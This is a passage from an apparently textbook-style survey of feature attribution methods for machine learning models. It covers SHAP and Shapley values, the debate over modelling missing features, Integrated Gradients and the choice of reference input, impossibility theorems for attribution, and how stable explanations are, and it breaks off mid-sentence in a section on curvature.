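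### Shapley values

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a team among its members. It is the rule that gave credit history and credit use 2 points each in the loan example. For a model with *M* features, let *v*(*S*) be the expected output when only the features in the set *S* are known. Feature *i* receives

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] · [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

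where the sum runs over all sets *S* that do not contain *i*. The second bracket is the change when *i* joins the set. The first is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*, so φᵢ is the feature's average effect over all orders. In the snow example, with grey standing for absence, the patch that comes first raises the output by 0.8 and the second adds nothing. Each patch therefore gets 0.4, the same as LIME's weight in a very wide neighbourhood.

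Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and three earlier uses of Shapley values all produce the same kind of explanation, a constant plus one number for each feature that is present. They proved that only one explanation of this kind has three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the constant and the attributions add up to the model's output. This is completeness, with *v* of the empty set as the baseline output.
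- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent gets zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its attribution does not fall.

The solution is the Shapley value, and Lundberg and Lee named the resulting attributions SHAP values, for Shapley additive explanations. LIME's usual weights violate local accuracy, consistency or both. The theorem makes the answer unique only after someone has chosen *v*, and most of the later disputes are about that choice. The same formula can also divide an output among a language model's internal features instead of its inputs.

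Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide credit themselves. In one story, a sickness score is 5 if a patient has only one of fever and cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if the patient has neither. The first symptom to arrive adds 5 and the second subtracts 3, so each symptom's Shapley value is the average, 1. People's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. This suggests that SHAP matches a common sense of fair division, but SHAP could still mislead a patient with both symptoms, because it gives the cough a positive attribution even though curing only the cough would raise the score from 2 to 5.

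### Estimating the values by sampling

With 20 features there are more than a million sets *S*, so programs usually estimate Shapley values. One method draws a random order of the features and a random row from the data. It then replaces the row's values with those of the input under study, one feature at a time in that order, and credits each feature with the resulting change in output. Averaging over many orders and rows brings the estimate closer to the true value.

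Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses a regression like LIME's with different weights. For a set of *k* present features out of *M*, the weight is

(*M* − 1) / [C(*M*, *k*) · *k* · (*M* − *k*)]

where C(*M*, *k*) is the number of sets of size *k*. With ten features, a set of one or nine gets a weight of 0.1, while a set of five gets about 0.0014. The empty and the full set get infinite weight, which forces the attributions to add up correctly. LIME treats a photo with only one patch left as far from the original and almost ignores it, whereas Kernel SHAP gives it as much weight as a photo with only one patch missing. SHAP is therefore local only in the sense that it explains a single input. It does not describe how the model behaves on inputs close to it.

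To compare the methods' noise, Lundberg and Lee estimated one feature's attribution 200 times at each sample size for two decision trees, one with ten features and one that used only 3 of 100. Kernel SHAP needed fewer queries than sampling random feature orders to reach the same accuracy. LIME's values could differ substantially from the Shapley values, and more samples would not remove this difference because it comes from the weights.

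### A feature that the model never reads

Lundberg and Lee defined *v*(*S*) by conditioning on the known features, which means averaging the output over inputs that share their values. This average is hard to compute, so they approximated it by assuming that the features are independent. The known features then keep their values while the others take values from random rows of the data. The two averages are equal when the features are independent, but they can differ greatly when they aren't.

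*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a minimal example. A model outputs the feature *x*₁ and does not use a second feature, *x*₂. In the data, the two features are always equal and are 0 or 1 equally often, so the mean output is 0.5. The input to explain is (1, 1), for which the model outputs 1.

| Known features | *v* with independent replacement | *v* with conditioning |
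|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *x*₁ | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two methods give different attributions because of the third row. When *x*₂ is 1, *x*₁ must be 1 too, so conditioning on *x*₂ raises the expected output to 1. Whichever feature comes first then adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an attribution of 0.25. Under independent replacement, *x*₁ adds 0.5 in either order and *x*₂ adds nothing, so the attributions are 0.5 and 0. But computing these attributions requires querying the model at (1, 0) and (0, 1), inputs that can never occur.

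Other models give the same output as this one on every possible row of data, and they make the trade-off clearer:

| Model | Attributions with independent replacement | Attributions with conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| *x*₂ | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| (*x*₁ + *x*₂) / 2 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| 11*x*₁ − 10*x*₂ | 5.5 and −5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

Conditioning gives these models the same attributions because it depends only on their outputs on real data. Independent replacement distinguishes them, but in the last row the attributions are ten times the size of the output difference they explain, only because of how the model behaves on impossible inputs.

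### The dispute over missing features

Janzing and colleagues argue on causal grounds that independent replacement is correct and that Lundberg and Lee's approximation was better than their definition. They distinguish the true features of a person or object from the numbers that someone enters into the program. The true features may depend on one another, but only the entered numbers cause the output, and a user could enter any combination. To learn what an input does, they propose setting it by hand, which breaks its link to the other inputs, and letting those vary together as they usually do. Averaging the output under this intervention gives exactly the *v* of independent replacement.

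They also compared the two definitions on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone measurements of people's movements. Independent replacement had smaller errors, but this adds little to the causal argument because they defined the correct attribution as the feature's weight times its distance from the mean. For a linear model, independent replacement returns that quantity by definition.

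Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a "catch-22". They see a benefit in crediting features that the model does not use. If a lender's model uses postcode but not race, and postcode predicts race, conditioning can give race a nonzero attribution and alert an auditor to the proxy. However, the attributions then depend on which features the auditor includes. For example, a model might output 1 only if two independent features, *A* and *B*, are both 1, where each is 1 half the time. For the input (1, 1), each gets an attribution of 0.375. If the auditor adds a feature *C* that always equals *B*, the paper's formulas give *A* 0.417 and *B* and *C* 0.167 each. *B*'s attribution falls by more than half, although the model has not changed. If *B* were a protected attribute, adding a redundant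 feature would make the model look less dependent on it.

One objection to replacing features independently is that it produces off-distribution inputs, so the explanation depends on how the model happens to extrapolate. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that people can even build models whose LIME and SHAP explanations hide what the models rely on.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position, which requires knowing how the features affect one another in the world. Setting a feature also changes the features it causes. In the example with the unread feature, if *x*₂ causes *x*₁, setting *x*₂ to 1 makes *x*₁ equal to 1, and each feature gets 0.25. If *x*₁ causes *x*₂, or a third factor causes both, setting *x*₂ has no effect on *x*₁, and the attributions are 0.5 and 0. These attributions have a clear causal meaning, but auditors seldom know the causal relations among all the columns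 in a dataset.

The attributions of 0.5 and 0 seem right for someone who wants to know which inputs the program reads. A lender that must report the factors its model scored should not list *x*₂. The two attributions of 0.25 measure how much someone who knew only part of the input would learn about the output. Both pairs are useful, but software can mislead users when it reports one of them as "feature importance" without saying which.

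One way to avoid impossible inputs is to train the model on masked text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, to fill in text in which a special mask had replaced random words or parts of words. Masking a word to measure its effect therefore gives the model a kind of input it saw in training. This does not help with models already trained in the usual way. It also doesn't settle how to share credit between two words that carry the same information, since masking one may change nothing while the other remains visible.

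### What the sum leaves out

Some of Kumar and colleagues' criticisms apply to both definitions. For example, if a model multiplies several independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, even if one is a hundred times larger than another. The expected output stays at zero until the last feature is known, so that feature gets all the credit, and each feature comes last in the same number of orderings.

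People also cannot tell from a positive attribution how to improve their result. Kumar and colleagues consider a score of 2 − (*x* − 1)², where *x* follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average score is 0. Someone with *x* = 1 has a score of 2, so *x* receives an attribution of +2. But 2 is the highest possible score, so raising or lowering *x* would reduce it. A related, more general theorem about the limits of Integrated Gradients also covers SHAP.

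The user studies that Kumar and colleagues cite are less encouraging than Ribeiro and colleagues' husky experiment. In one, many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready to deploy. Another found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. Neither result contradicts the husky experiment, whose participants were looking for an obvious flaw that affected every photo.

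### Irrelevant features that outrank relevant ones

Huang and Marques-Silva's objection applies even when the features are independent and the Shapley values are exact. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they presented small classifiers in which an irrelevant feature has a nonzero Shapley value while a relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of true-or-false inputs.

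The simplest example comes from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*. Their regression tree has two binary features, and all four inputs are equally likely:

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At (1, 1), the value of *x*₁ alone guarantees an output of 1, so *x*₂ is irrelevant. The mean output is 0.75. If *x*₁ comes first, it raises the expected output to 1, and *x*₂ then has no effect. If *x*₂ comes first, it raises the expected output to 1.25, and *x*₁ then lowers it to 1. Averaging over the two orders gives *x*₁ a Shapley value of 0 (from +0.25 and −0.25) and *x*₂ a value of 0.25 (from 0 and +0.5). In another of the group's examples, with three features, the only relevant feature gets 0, while the two irrelevant ones get 0.083 and −0.5.

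These numbers are correct under SHAP's definition, because knowing *x*₂ does change the expected output as long as *x*₁ is unknown. But the example contradicts the common reading that a feature with zero attribution does not matter and one with a larger attribution matters more. Changing *x*₁ alone would move the output from 1 to 1.5, while changing *x*₂ alone would do nothing.

Nobody knows how often this happens in models trained on real data. *The Explanation Game* (2025), by the same group, explains that one can choose the outputs at the ends of a tree's branches to force the scores to particular values, so the examples prove that the problem exists but are little evidence of how common it is. The problem also occurs outside tables of zeros and ones. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a model with the same fault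 that has continuous inputs, a continuous output and bounded slopes.

### Corrected scores

Létoffé and colleagues (2024) blame the choice of *v* and keep Shapley's formula. They propose setting *v*(*S*) to 1 if the features in *S* guarantee the prediction and to 0 otherwise. In the two-feature tree, any set containing *x*₁ then has value 1, so *x*₁ scores 1 and *x*₂ scores 0. They prove that with this definition a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) extends the approach to a second measure of voting power. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper on database queries, proposes another family of measures based on the Shapley value as a possible remedy.

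Checking for a guarantee can take a lot of computation. Létoffé and colleagues proved that computing the corrected scores is NP-hard for some logical circuits whose ordinary SHAP scores can be computed quickly, so a fast general algorithm is unlikely to exist. They therefore also tried a change that requires less computation, in which *v*(*S*) is the probability that the prediction stays the same when only the features in *S* are fixed. They ran the standard SHAP software on every input of six small trees from Huang and Marques-Silva's work. In 43 of the 112 cases, the standard scores were larger in absolute value for an irrelevant feature than for a relevant one. This never happened with the changed scores, though the change does not rule it out for every model.

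Létoffé and colleagues (2026) compared SHAP with nuSHAP, which estimates the corrected scores by sampling. They scored the similarity of the two programs' top five features from 0 to 1, giving the highest ranks the most weight. The average was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers, below 0.1 on one with many more features and close to zero on MNIST digits. The choice of *v* therefore strongly affects the ranking, but these results don't show that nuSHAP's ranking is better. For complex models, nuSHAP checks the guarantee only against a sample of inputs. In a sample of digit images, a few exact pixel values may occur in no other image, and they then count as a guarantee only because the sample contains no counterexample.

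Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence of SHAP that cites its "demonstrated effectiveness", its part in discoveries published in leading journals and more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper by May 2025. They reply, correctly, that popularity does not establish rigour, and argue that researchers should reassess the main conclusions they have drawn with SHAP. This is most urgent where a conclusion treats a score as the effect of changing a feature. Researchers can check this directly for an individual prediction by changing the feature to another realistic value and running the model again.

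## Integrated Gradients, the reference input and a proof of its limits

SHAP switches features from absent to present one at a time. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed changing all of them gradually and together, and adding up the gradients along the way. They wanted to correct a fault of the plain gradient, which they illustrated with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

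*f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*)

The output rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient map assigns *x* a score of 0, although *x* alone raised the output from 0 to 1. Image classifiers flatten out in a similar way. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) faded a photo in from black and plotted the output of Inception V4. The score of the correct class rose while the photo was still dark and then barely changed. The gradient for the photo at full brightness can therefore be tiny even for pixels the network depends on.

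### Gradients along a straight line

Integrated Gradients starts at a reference input *x*′ and moves in a straight line to the input *x*. Feature *i* receives

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ (*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) dα

which is the average slope along the line times the distance that the feature travels. In the example with reference 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. With reference 1, the slope is 0 all the way and the attribution is 0. Both answers are correct, since *f*(2) − *f*(0) = 1 and *f*(2) − *f*(1) = 0, but they belong to different comparisons.

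Programs replace the integral with an average over *m* evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ(*x*) ≈ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) · (1/*m*) Σₖ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ (*x*′ + (*k*/*m*)(*x* − *x*′)), with *k* running from 1 to *m*

With five points, the example gives 0.8 instead of 1, and with 25 points it gives 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 points to come within 5%, and up to 1,000 for a translation network. Users can check the approximation using completeness. If the attributions do not add up to the network's output at the input minus its output at the reference, the approximation needs more points.

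### The axioms behind the method

Sundararajan and colleagues chose to argue from axioms because they did not trust experiments to settle which method was best. If someone alters the top-ranked pixels and the score drops, the ranking may be good, or the network may simply be reacting to a strange image. Besides completeness, they asked for these properties:

- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the reference differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. Completeness implies this.
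- **Implementation invariance:** two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never affects the output gets zero.
- **Linearity:** the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their attributions.
- **Symmetry:** two features get equal attributions if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and in the reference.

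The plain gradient violates sensitivity, as the one-ReLU network shows. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation avoid flat regions by taking one large step from the reference, but they violate implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that always agree:

ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁) − 1 − ReLU(*x*₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁ − 1) − ReLU(*x*₂))

At (3, 1), with reference (0, 0), both networks output 1, and Integrated Gradients assigns 1.5 to *x*₁ and −0.5 to *x*₂ in each. DeepLIFT gives the same attributions for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) justifies the axiom by arguing that attributions could otherwise carry information about the architecture. That is a good reason if one wants to know what the output depends on. But the axiom also means that Integrated Gradients cannot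 distinguish between two networks that compute the same function in different ways.

Integrated gradients corresponds to a cost-sharing rule that Aumann and Shapley published in 1974. Sundararajan and colleagues used a later theorem from the same literature, under which only methods that integrate gradients along paths satisfy completeness, implementation invariance, dummy and linearity together. They then proved that the straight line is the only single path that also respects symmetry.

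Averages over several paths can also satisfy all the axioms. Shapley values with a single reference are such an average, because each order of the features is a path that changes one feature at a time. For min(*x*₁, *x*₂) at (1, 3) with reference (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to *x*₁ because it is the smaller value along the straight line, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues called the preference between these answers "somewhat subjective". Their stronger argument is that a single order of the features in a 100 by 100 pixel image takes 10,000 queries, while the straight line takes a few hundred at most.

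Integrated Gradients has helped researchers find faults in networks. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicted whether molecules would be active against a target such as a protein, and noticed that several atoms received identical attributions although their neighbours differed. They traced this to the architecture, which made all atoms of the same type with the same number and kinds of bonds contribute identically. In a network that classified questions by the type of answer they called for, the attributions showed that the name "charles" pushed the prediction towards the yes-or-no type.

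### Black pixels and black references

The axioms hold for any reference, so they do not help in choosing one. Sundararajan and colleagues advised picking an input that scores close to zero and carries no signal, such as a black image or random noise for photos and a vector of zeros for each word of a text. A low score alone is not enough, because an imperceptibly altered photo of a microscope can score zero for "elephant". If that photo were the reference, traces of it would appear in the explanation of an elephant.

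With a black reference input, black pixels get no credit whatever the network does with them, because the formula multiplies by *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ, which is zero for those pixels. Sturmfels and colleagues found that the map for an image of a killer whale left out the black parts of the whale. A reference input of any other single colour has the same problem with pixels of that colour.

In data other than images, a value of zero may not mean that a feature is absent. In one example from medicine, a patient has a blood sugar level of 0, which would be fatal, and a model correctly predicts high risk. Integrated Gradients with an all-zeros reference gives blood sugar no credit for that prediction.

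### Shifting the input

A change in how the data is encoded can change the reference without anyone noticing. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, added the same vector *m* to every image and adjusted the network to compensate. A unit in the first layer with weights *w* and constant *b* computes *w* · *x* + *b*. If *b* is replaced by *b* − *w* · *m*, the unit's value on the shifted image is

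*w* · (*x* + *m*) + *b* − *w* · *m* = *w* · *x* + *b*

which is the same as before. The later layers, the prediction and the gradients therefore stay the same too.

Kindermans and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1 and made a copy adjusted for values from −1 to 0. Both had an accuracy of 98.3%. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, but gradient times input did not, because the input values had changed. Integrated Gradients with a reference of zeros also gave different maps, since zero is black in the first encoding and white in the second. When they defined the reference as the darkest value in the data, the two maps matched.

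They then used a checkerboard as the shift, and it appeared in the maps even with the darkest value as the reference. With a shift built from a hand-drawn cat, several methods produced a cat as the explanation for a digit. Of the attribution methods they tested, only PatternAttribution was unaffected, because it derives its reference from how the data varies.

This is better described as a hidden change of reference than as a defect in the integral. If the user moves the reference along with the data, the differences *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ and the gradients stay the same, and so do the attributions. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (2022) lists this property among the method's axioms as affine scale invariance. In the checkerboard experiment, a uniformly dark reference in the new encoding corresponds to a checkerboard in the old one, so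 the two maps were computed from different references.

The danger remains in practice. Many pipelines subtract each feature's average before training, so a reference of zeros represents an average input rather than an empty one. Kindermans and colleagues suggest that normalising the data would undo the shifts they tried, but not every possible transformation. They also point out that a cat on a digit is easy to spot, whereas a similar distortion in an audio or language model could go unnoticed.

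### Other references

Sturmfels and colleagues tried several alternatives to a black reference. The image farthest from the photo in pixel values avoids the blind spot, but it contains a lot of information about the photo, so it hardly represents absence. A blurred copy of the photo gives more weight to fine detail, because pixels that resemble their neighbours barely change when blurred. Random noise favours no colour, though some of its pixels will match the photo by chance.

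Averaging the attributions over many random references removes these accidental matches. Expected gradients does this with images drawn from the training data, but it needs more samples before the attributions add up correctly. In a version of MNIST where the brightness of a corner patch encoded the label, expected gradients highlighted the patch the network was using, while an edge detector outlined the digit. However, *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients often assigns too much importance to irrelevant background.

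Sturmfels and colleagues did not find a best reference. They tested references by removing the top-ranked pixels and measuring how far the score fell, and the blurred reference did particularly well when they removed pixels by blurring them. This kind of test requires choosing how to represent missing pixels, and it may favor explanations that represent them the same way.

### Curved paths and generative models

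Other researchers kept the endpoints but changed the path between them. The straight line from black passes through unnaturally dark versions of the photo, where the gradients may be unreliable. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) bends the path so that the least important pixels appear first. In the paper's examples, this left less noise in the explanation outside the object. More recent methods use a generative model, a network trained to turn random noise into realistic images. They run the model backwards to find the noise that corresponds to a photo, then use the images the model produces between that noise and the photo as the path.

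Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, pointed out that these methods change both the reference and the shape of the path. The endpoints alone determine the total attribution, so bending the path between them can only move credit from some pixels to others. If the model is a sum of separate functions of each pixel, bending the path does not change the attributions.

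One of the methods uses optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. Kavak and Wachinger showed that when the cost is squared distance, the optimal paths are straight lines, so the exact version of that method would be ordinary Integrated Gradients with a different reference input.

They then tested simplified versions of the generative methods on three collections of photos, with two classifiers and nine measures of quality. The generators were a diffusion model, which removes noise step by step, and a flow-matching model, whose paths are straighter. The table shows how often each simplification made a statistically clear difference in 48 comparisons.

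| Simplification | Generator | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straighten the path, keep the endpoints | Diffusion | 33 | 12 | 3 |
| | Flow matching | 10 | 25 | 13 |
| Also shuffle the references among the photos | Diffusion | 17 | 28 | 3 |
| | Flow matching | 16 | 28 | 4 |
| Drop the generator and use a straight line from random noise | Diffusion | 40 | 8 | 0 |
| | Flow matching | 23 | 20 | 5 |

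The second simplification is compared with the straightened path, and the other two with the full generative method. Straightening the flow-matching paths made results worse slightly more often than better, but six of the 13 worse results came from a single measure. Neither the curves nor matching noise to photos helped consistently.

Kavak and Wachinger tried 15 methods, and the best one averaged attributions along 16 straight lines from independent noise images. It came first on seven of the nine measures. The strongest pixel in its maps fell on the object in 85% of cases, compared with 71% for a black reference and 79% for the flow-matching paths. Its maps also changed more when they were computed for a different class.

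Some of the measures may favour this method because they replace removed pixels with the dataset's average colour, which is usually near the mid-grey around which the noise varies. The measures of location and class sensitivity don't involve removing pixels, but their results agree with those of the removal measures. The experiments did not cover methods that follow paths through the compressed codes of an autoencoder, which may behave differently.

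### Two opposite slopes with the same attribution

Even with a better reference, an attribution does not show how a function behaves near the input. For a single feature with reference 0 and input 1, Integrated Gradients gives an attribution of 1 both for *f*(*x*) = *x* and for a function that starts at 0, rises to 2 at *x* = 0.5 and then falls, passing through 1 at *x* = 1. Yet at the input the first function is increasing and the second is decreasing.

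| | *f*(*x*) = *x* | Rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Output at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output at 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Output at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slope at 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Attribution | 1 | 1 |

Any complete method must give *x* an attribution of 1 for both functions, because *x* is the only feature and the attributions must sum to the difference in output. But a small increase in *x* raises the first function's output and lowers the second's.

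Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues turned this observation into a general theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), later published in PNAS. In their setup, a user wants to know how the output behaves when one feature varies within a distance δ of its present value. There are two candidate behaviours, for example that the output rises with the feature (A) or falls (B). The user must choose between A and B from the attributions alone, and may randomize the choice.

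The true positive rate is the lowest probability of answering B over all models that behave as in B. The true negative rate is the lowest probability of answering A over all models that behave as in A. The theorem states that

true negative rate ≤ 1 − true positive rate

A user who ignores the attributions and answers B with probability *p* has a true positive rate of *p* and a true negative rate of 1 − *p*, which reaches the limit. No rule for reading the attributions can guarantee more.

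The theorem needs three assumptions:

1. The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and the usual form of SHAP, which replaces features independently, both qualify.
2. The reference differs from the input by more than δ in the feature concerned. If there are many references, some of them must.
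3. The class of possible models includes functions that behave in the chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

Bilodeau and colleagues also note that Integrated Gradients is complete only under somewhat stronger conditions than its inventors stated. For instance, max(*x*₁, *x*₂) is not differentiable anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so it has no gradient there to integrate.

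### How the proof works

The proof generalises the table above. Bilodeau and colleagues keep the function fixed near the input and change it farther away, so that its output at the reference gives whatever attribution they want. For example, suppose the input is 1, the reference is 0, and the function equals *x* above 0.5 but climbs to 5 as *x* goes down to 0. The attribution is then 1 − 5 = −4, though the slope at the input is still 1. For several features, they add together one function per feature, and linearity lets them treat each feature separately.

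Every attribution is therefore compatible with every behaviour near the input, so a model with behaviour A and a model with behaviour B can have the same attributions. The user cannot tell these two models apart and so answers B with the same probability *h* for both. The true positive rate is then at most *h* and the true negative rate at most 1 − *h*, so their sum is at most 1.

Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness and linearity, but the result shows that its attributions cannot be used to infer the model's behaviour near the input. Sarpong and Commey overstate this result when they summarise it as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

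### Local behaviour, recourse and spurious features

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in a small enough neighbourhood, the plain gradient can distinguish a model that barely responds to a feature from one that responds clearly, with both rates equal to 1. Complete methods such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP cannot guarantee better than chance even there, because their values also depend on how the model behaves at the distant reference.

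A second consequence is that a positive attribution for income does not guarantee that a higher income would raise an applicant's score. This matters for recourse, the question of what an applicant should change to get a better decision.

The third concerns spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray. A zero attribution for the watermark's pixels does not show that the model ignores them, since a strong response near the input can be offset by the output at the reference. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers inferred from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival, which may be true but does not follow from the values.

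Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result, which addresses the objection that the theorem concerns the worst case and that models built to deceive an attribution method are rare. They average over a very simple class, the functions *ax*ⁿ − *x*, where *a* follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Under a condition on the references, the sign of a complete attribution at *x* = 1 disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time.

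For instance, if *n* = 2 and half the references are 0.8 and half are −0.8, the attribution is 0.36*a* − 1 and the slope is 2*a* − 1. Their signs differ when *a* lies between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens 31% of the time.

They also tested networks trained in the ordinary way on five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and varied individual features of 20 test examples by up to 10% of the feature's range. They then checked whether the attributions predicted the direction in which the output changed, or which features it was most sensitive to. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to chance in almost all cases. On the tabular datasets, gradients and LIME sometimes did much better.

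Every method was close to chance on the images, but the experiment tested only single pixels, ten per image. A heatmap that is useless for predicting the effect of one pixel could still locate an important region.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not apply to classes of models that are simple enough. For a linear model, all the methods in the experiment recover the behaviour exactly. If a user knows that a model's output always rises or always falls with a certain feature, but not which, they can tell from a nonzero Integrated Gradients value, because the slope keeps the same sign along the whole line. The theorem still applies if we only limit how steep the model can be, because the proof also works with gentle slopes.

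Even for a linear model, a correct attribution to a variable doesn't show that the variable is statistically related to the target. Haufe and colleagues include Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME among the methods that give weight to variables with no such relation, like age in their blood pressure example.

Integrated Gradients may be useful for questions that do not concern the neighbourhood of the input, such as how an input compares with a particular reference. It divides the difference between the two outputs among the input features. Equal attributions for different atoms exposed the fault in the chemistry network, and finding it did not require knowing what a small change to an atom would do.

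When the question is about behaviour near the input, the user can query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse the simplest procedure, which draws *n* random values of the feature within δ and reports a dependence if any of them changes the output by more than ε. If the model's slope is never steeper than *L*, the true negative rate is 1 and the true positive rate is

1 − (1 − 2ε / (*L*δ))ⁿ

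With *L* = 1, a range of 5% and a threshold of 1%, five queries give a true positive rate of 92% for one feature. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. A watermark of ten pixels requires about 20,000, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that in the worst case no procedure can do much better.

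## Explanations that change when the prediction does not

An explanation that is correct for one input may not hold for an almost identical one. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) shows two photos of a bull mastiff that most people could not tell apart. A classifier gives "bull mastiff" a probability of 0.7308 for one and 0.7307 for the other, yet the gradient maps are very different. An explanation can also change for the same input if a developer retrains the network, even when the new network is just as accurate.

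### Measuring stability across similar inputs

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that an explanation should stay roughly constant near the input it explains, because people use it to anticipate what the model will do there. They measure instability by the largest ratio between the change in the explanation and the change in the input:

*L*(*x*) = max ‖φ(*x*) − φ(*x*′)‖ / ‖*x* − *x*′‖, over all *x*′ within a small distance of *x*

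Here φ(*x*) is the list of attributions for *x*, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. If *L* is 100, a change of 0.01 in the input can change the explanation by as much as 1. *L* is a local version of the Lipschitz constant. Its exact maximum is unknown, so they searched for it by computing up to 200 explanations per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. For a dataset of criminal defendants, whose features are mostly categorical, they compared each defendant only with similar defendants in the test data.

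LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a linear classifier with two features, but their explanations for a small neural network varied a lot between neighbouring points. On MNIST digits, this instability significantly affected every method tested. Methods that query the model on altered inputs were generally less stable than those based on gradients. LIME was the most sensitive, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola attribute to its use of a few large patches. Even random noise that barely changed the predicted probability sometimes changed LIME's maps dramatically.

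This ordering is only rough evidence about the methods. LIME samples randomly, so two runs on the same photo differ, and dividing that difference by a tiny change in the input gives a large ratio. The ratio also depends on the scale of the attributions, so multiplying them all by ten makes *L* ten times larger without changing which features rank highest.

In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare the SHAP values of different texts with the same label. Their score is the average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of attributions are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. They acknowledge that noise in SHAP affects the score. A low score also may not indicate a fault, because if one film review praises the acting and another the music, faithful explanations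 should highlight different words.

Deliberately chosen changes to an image can affect its explanation map much more than random noise does. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019) found that imperceptible changes can greatly alter the map without changing the prediction. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) found that the new map can resemble the map of a different image. This worked for all six explanation methods they tried, including Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, and the predicted class never changed. A doctor who looked only at the image and the diagnosis would have no reason to suspect that the map had been manipulated.

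### Curvature

A function's output can change slowly while its slope changes quickly. Consider

*f*(*x*) = *x* + sin(100*x*)/50, with slope *f*′(*x*) = 1 + 2 cos(100*x*)

The sine term changes the output by at most 0.02, so a graph of *f* looks almost like a straight line. But between *x* = 0 and *x* = 0.031, the slope falls from 3 to −1 while the output rises by only about 0.03. An explanation based on the slope would correctly show a strong positive effect at the first point and a negative effect at the second.

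The rate at which the slope changes is the curvature, or second derivative. Here it is −200 sin(100*x*), which is never larger than 200 in absolute value. In general, if the curvature between two inputs is at most *K* in every direction, then

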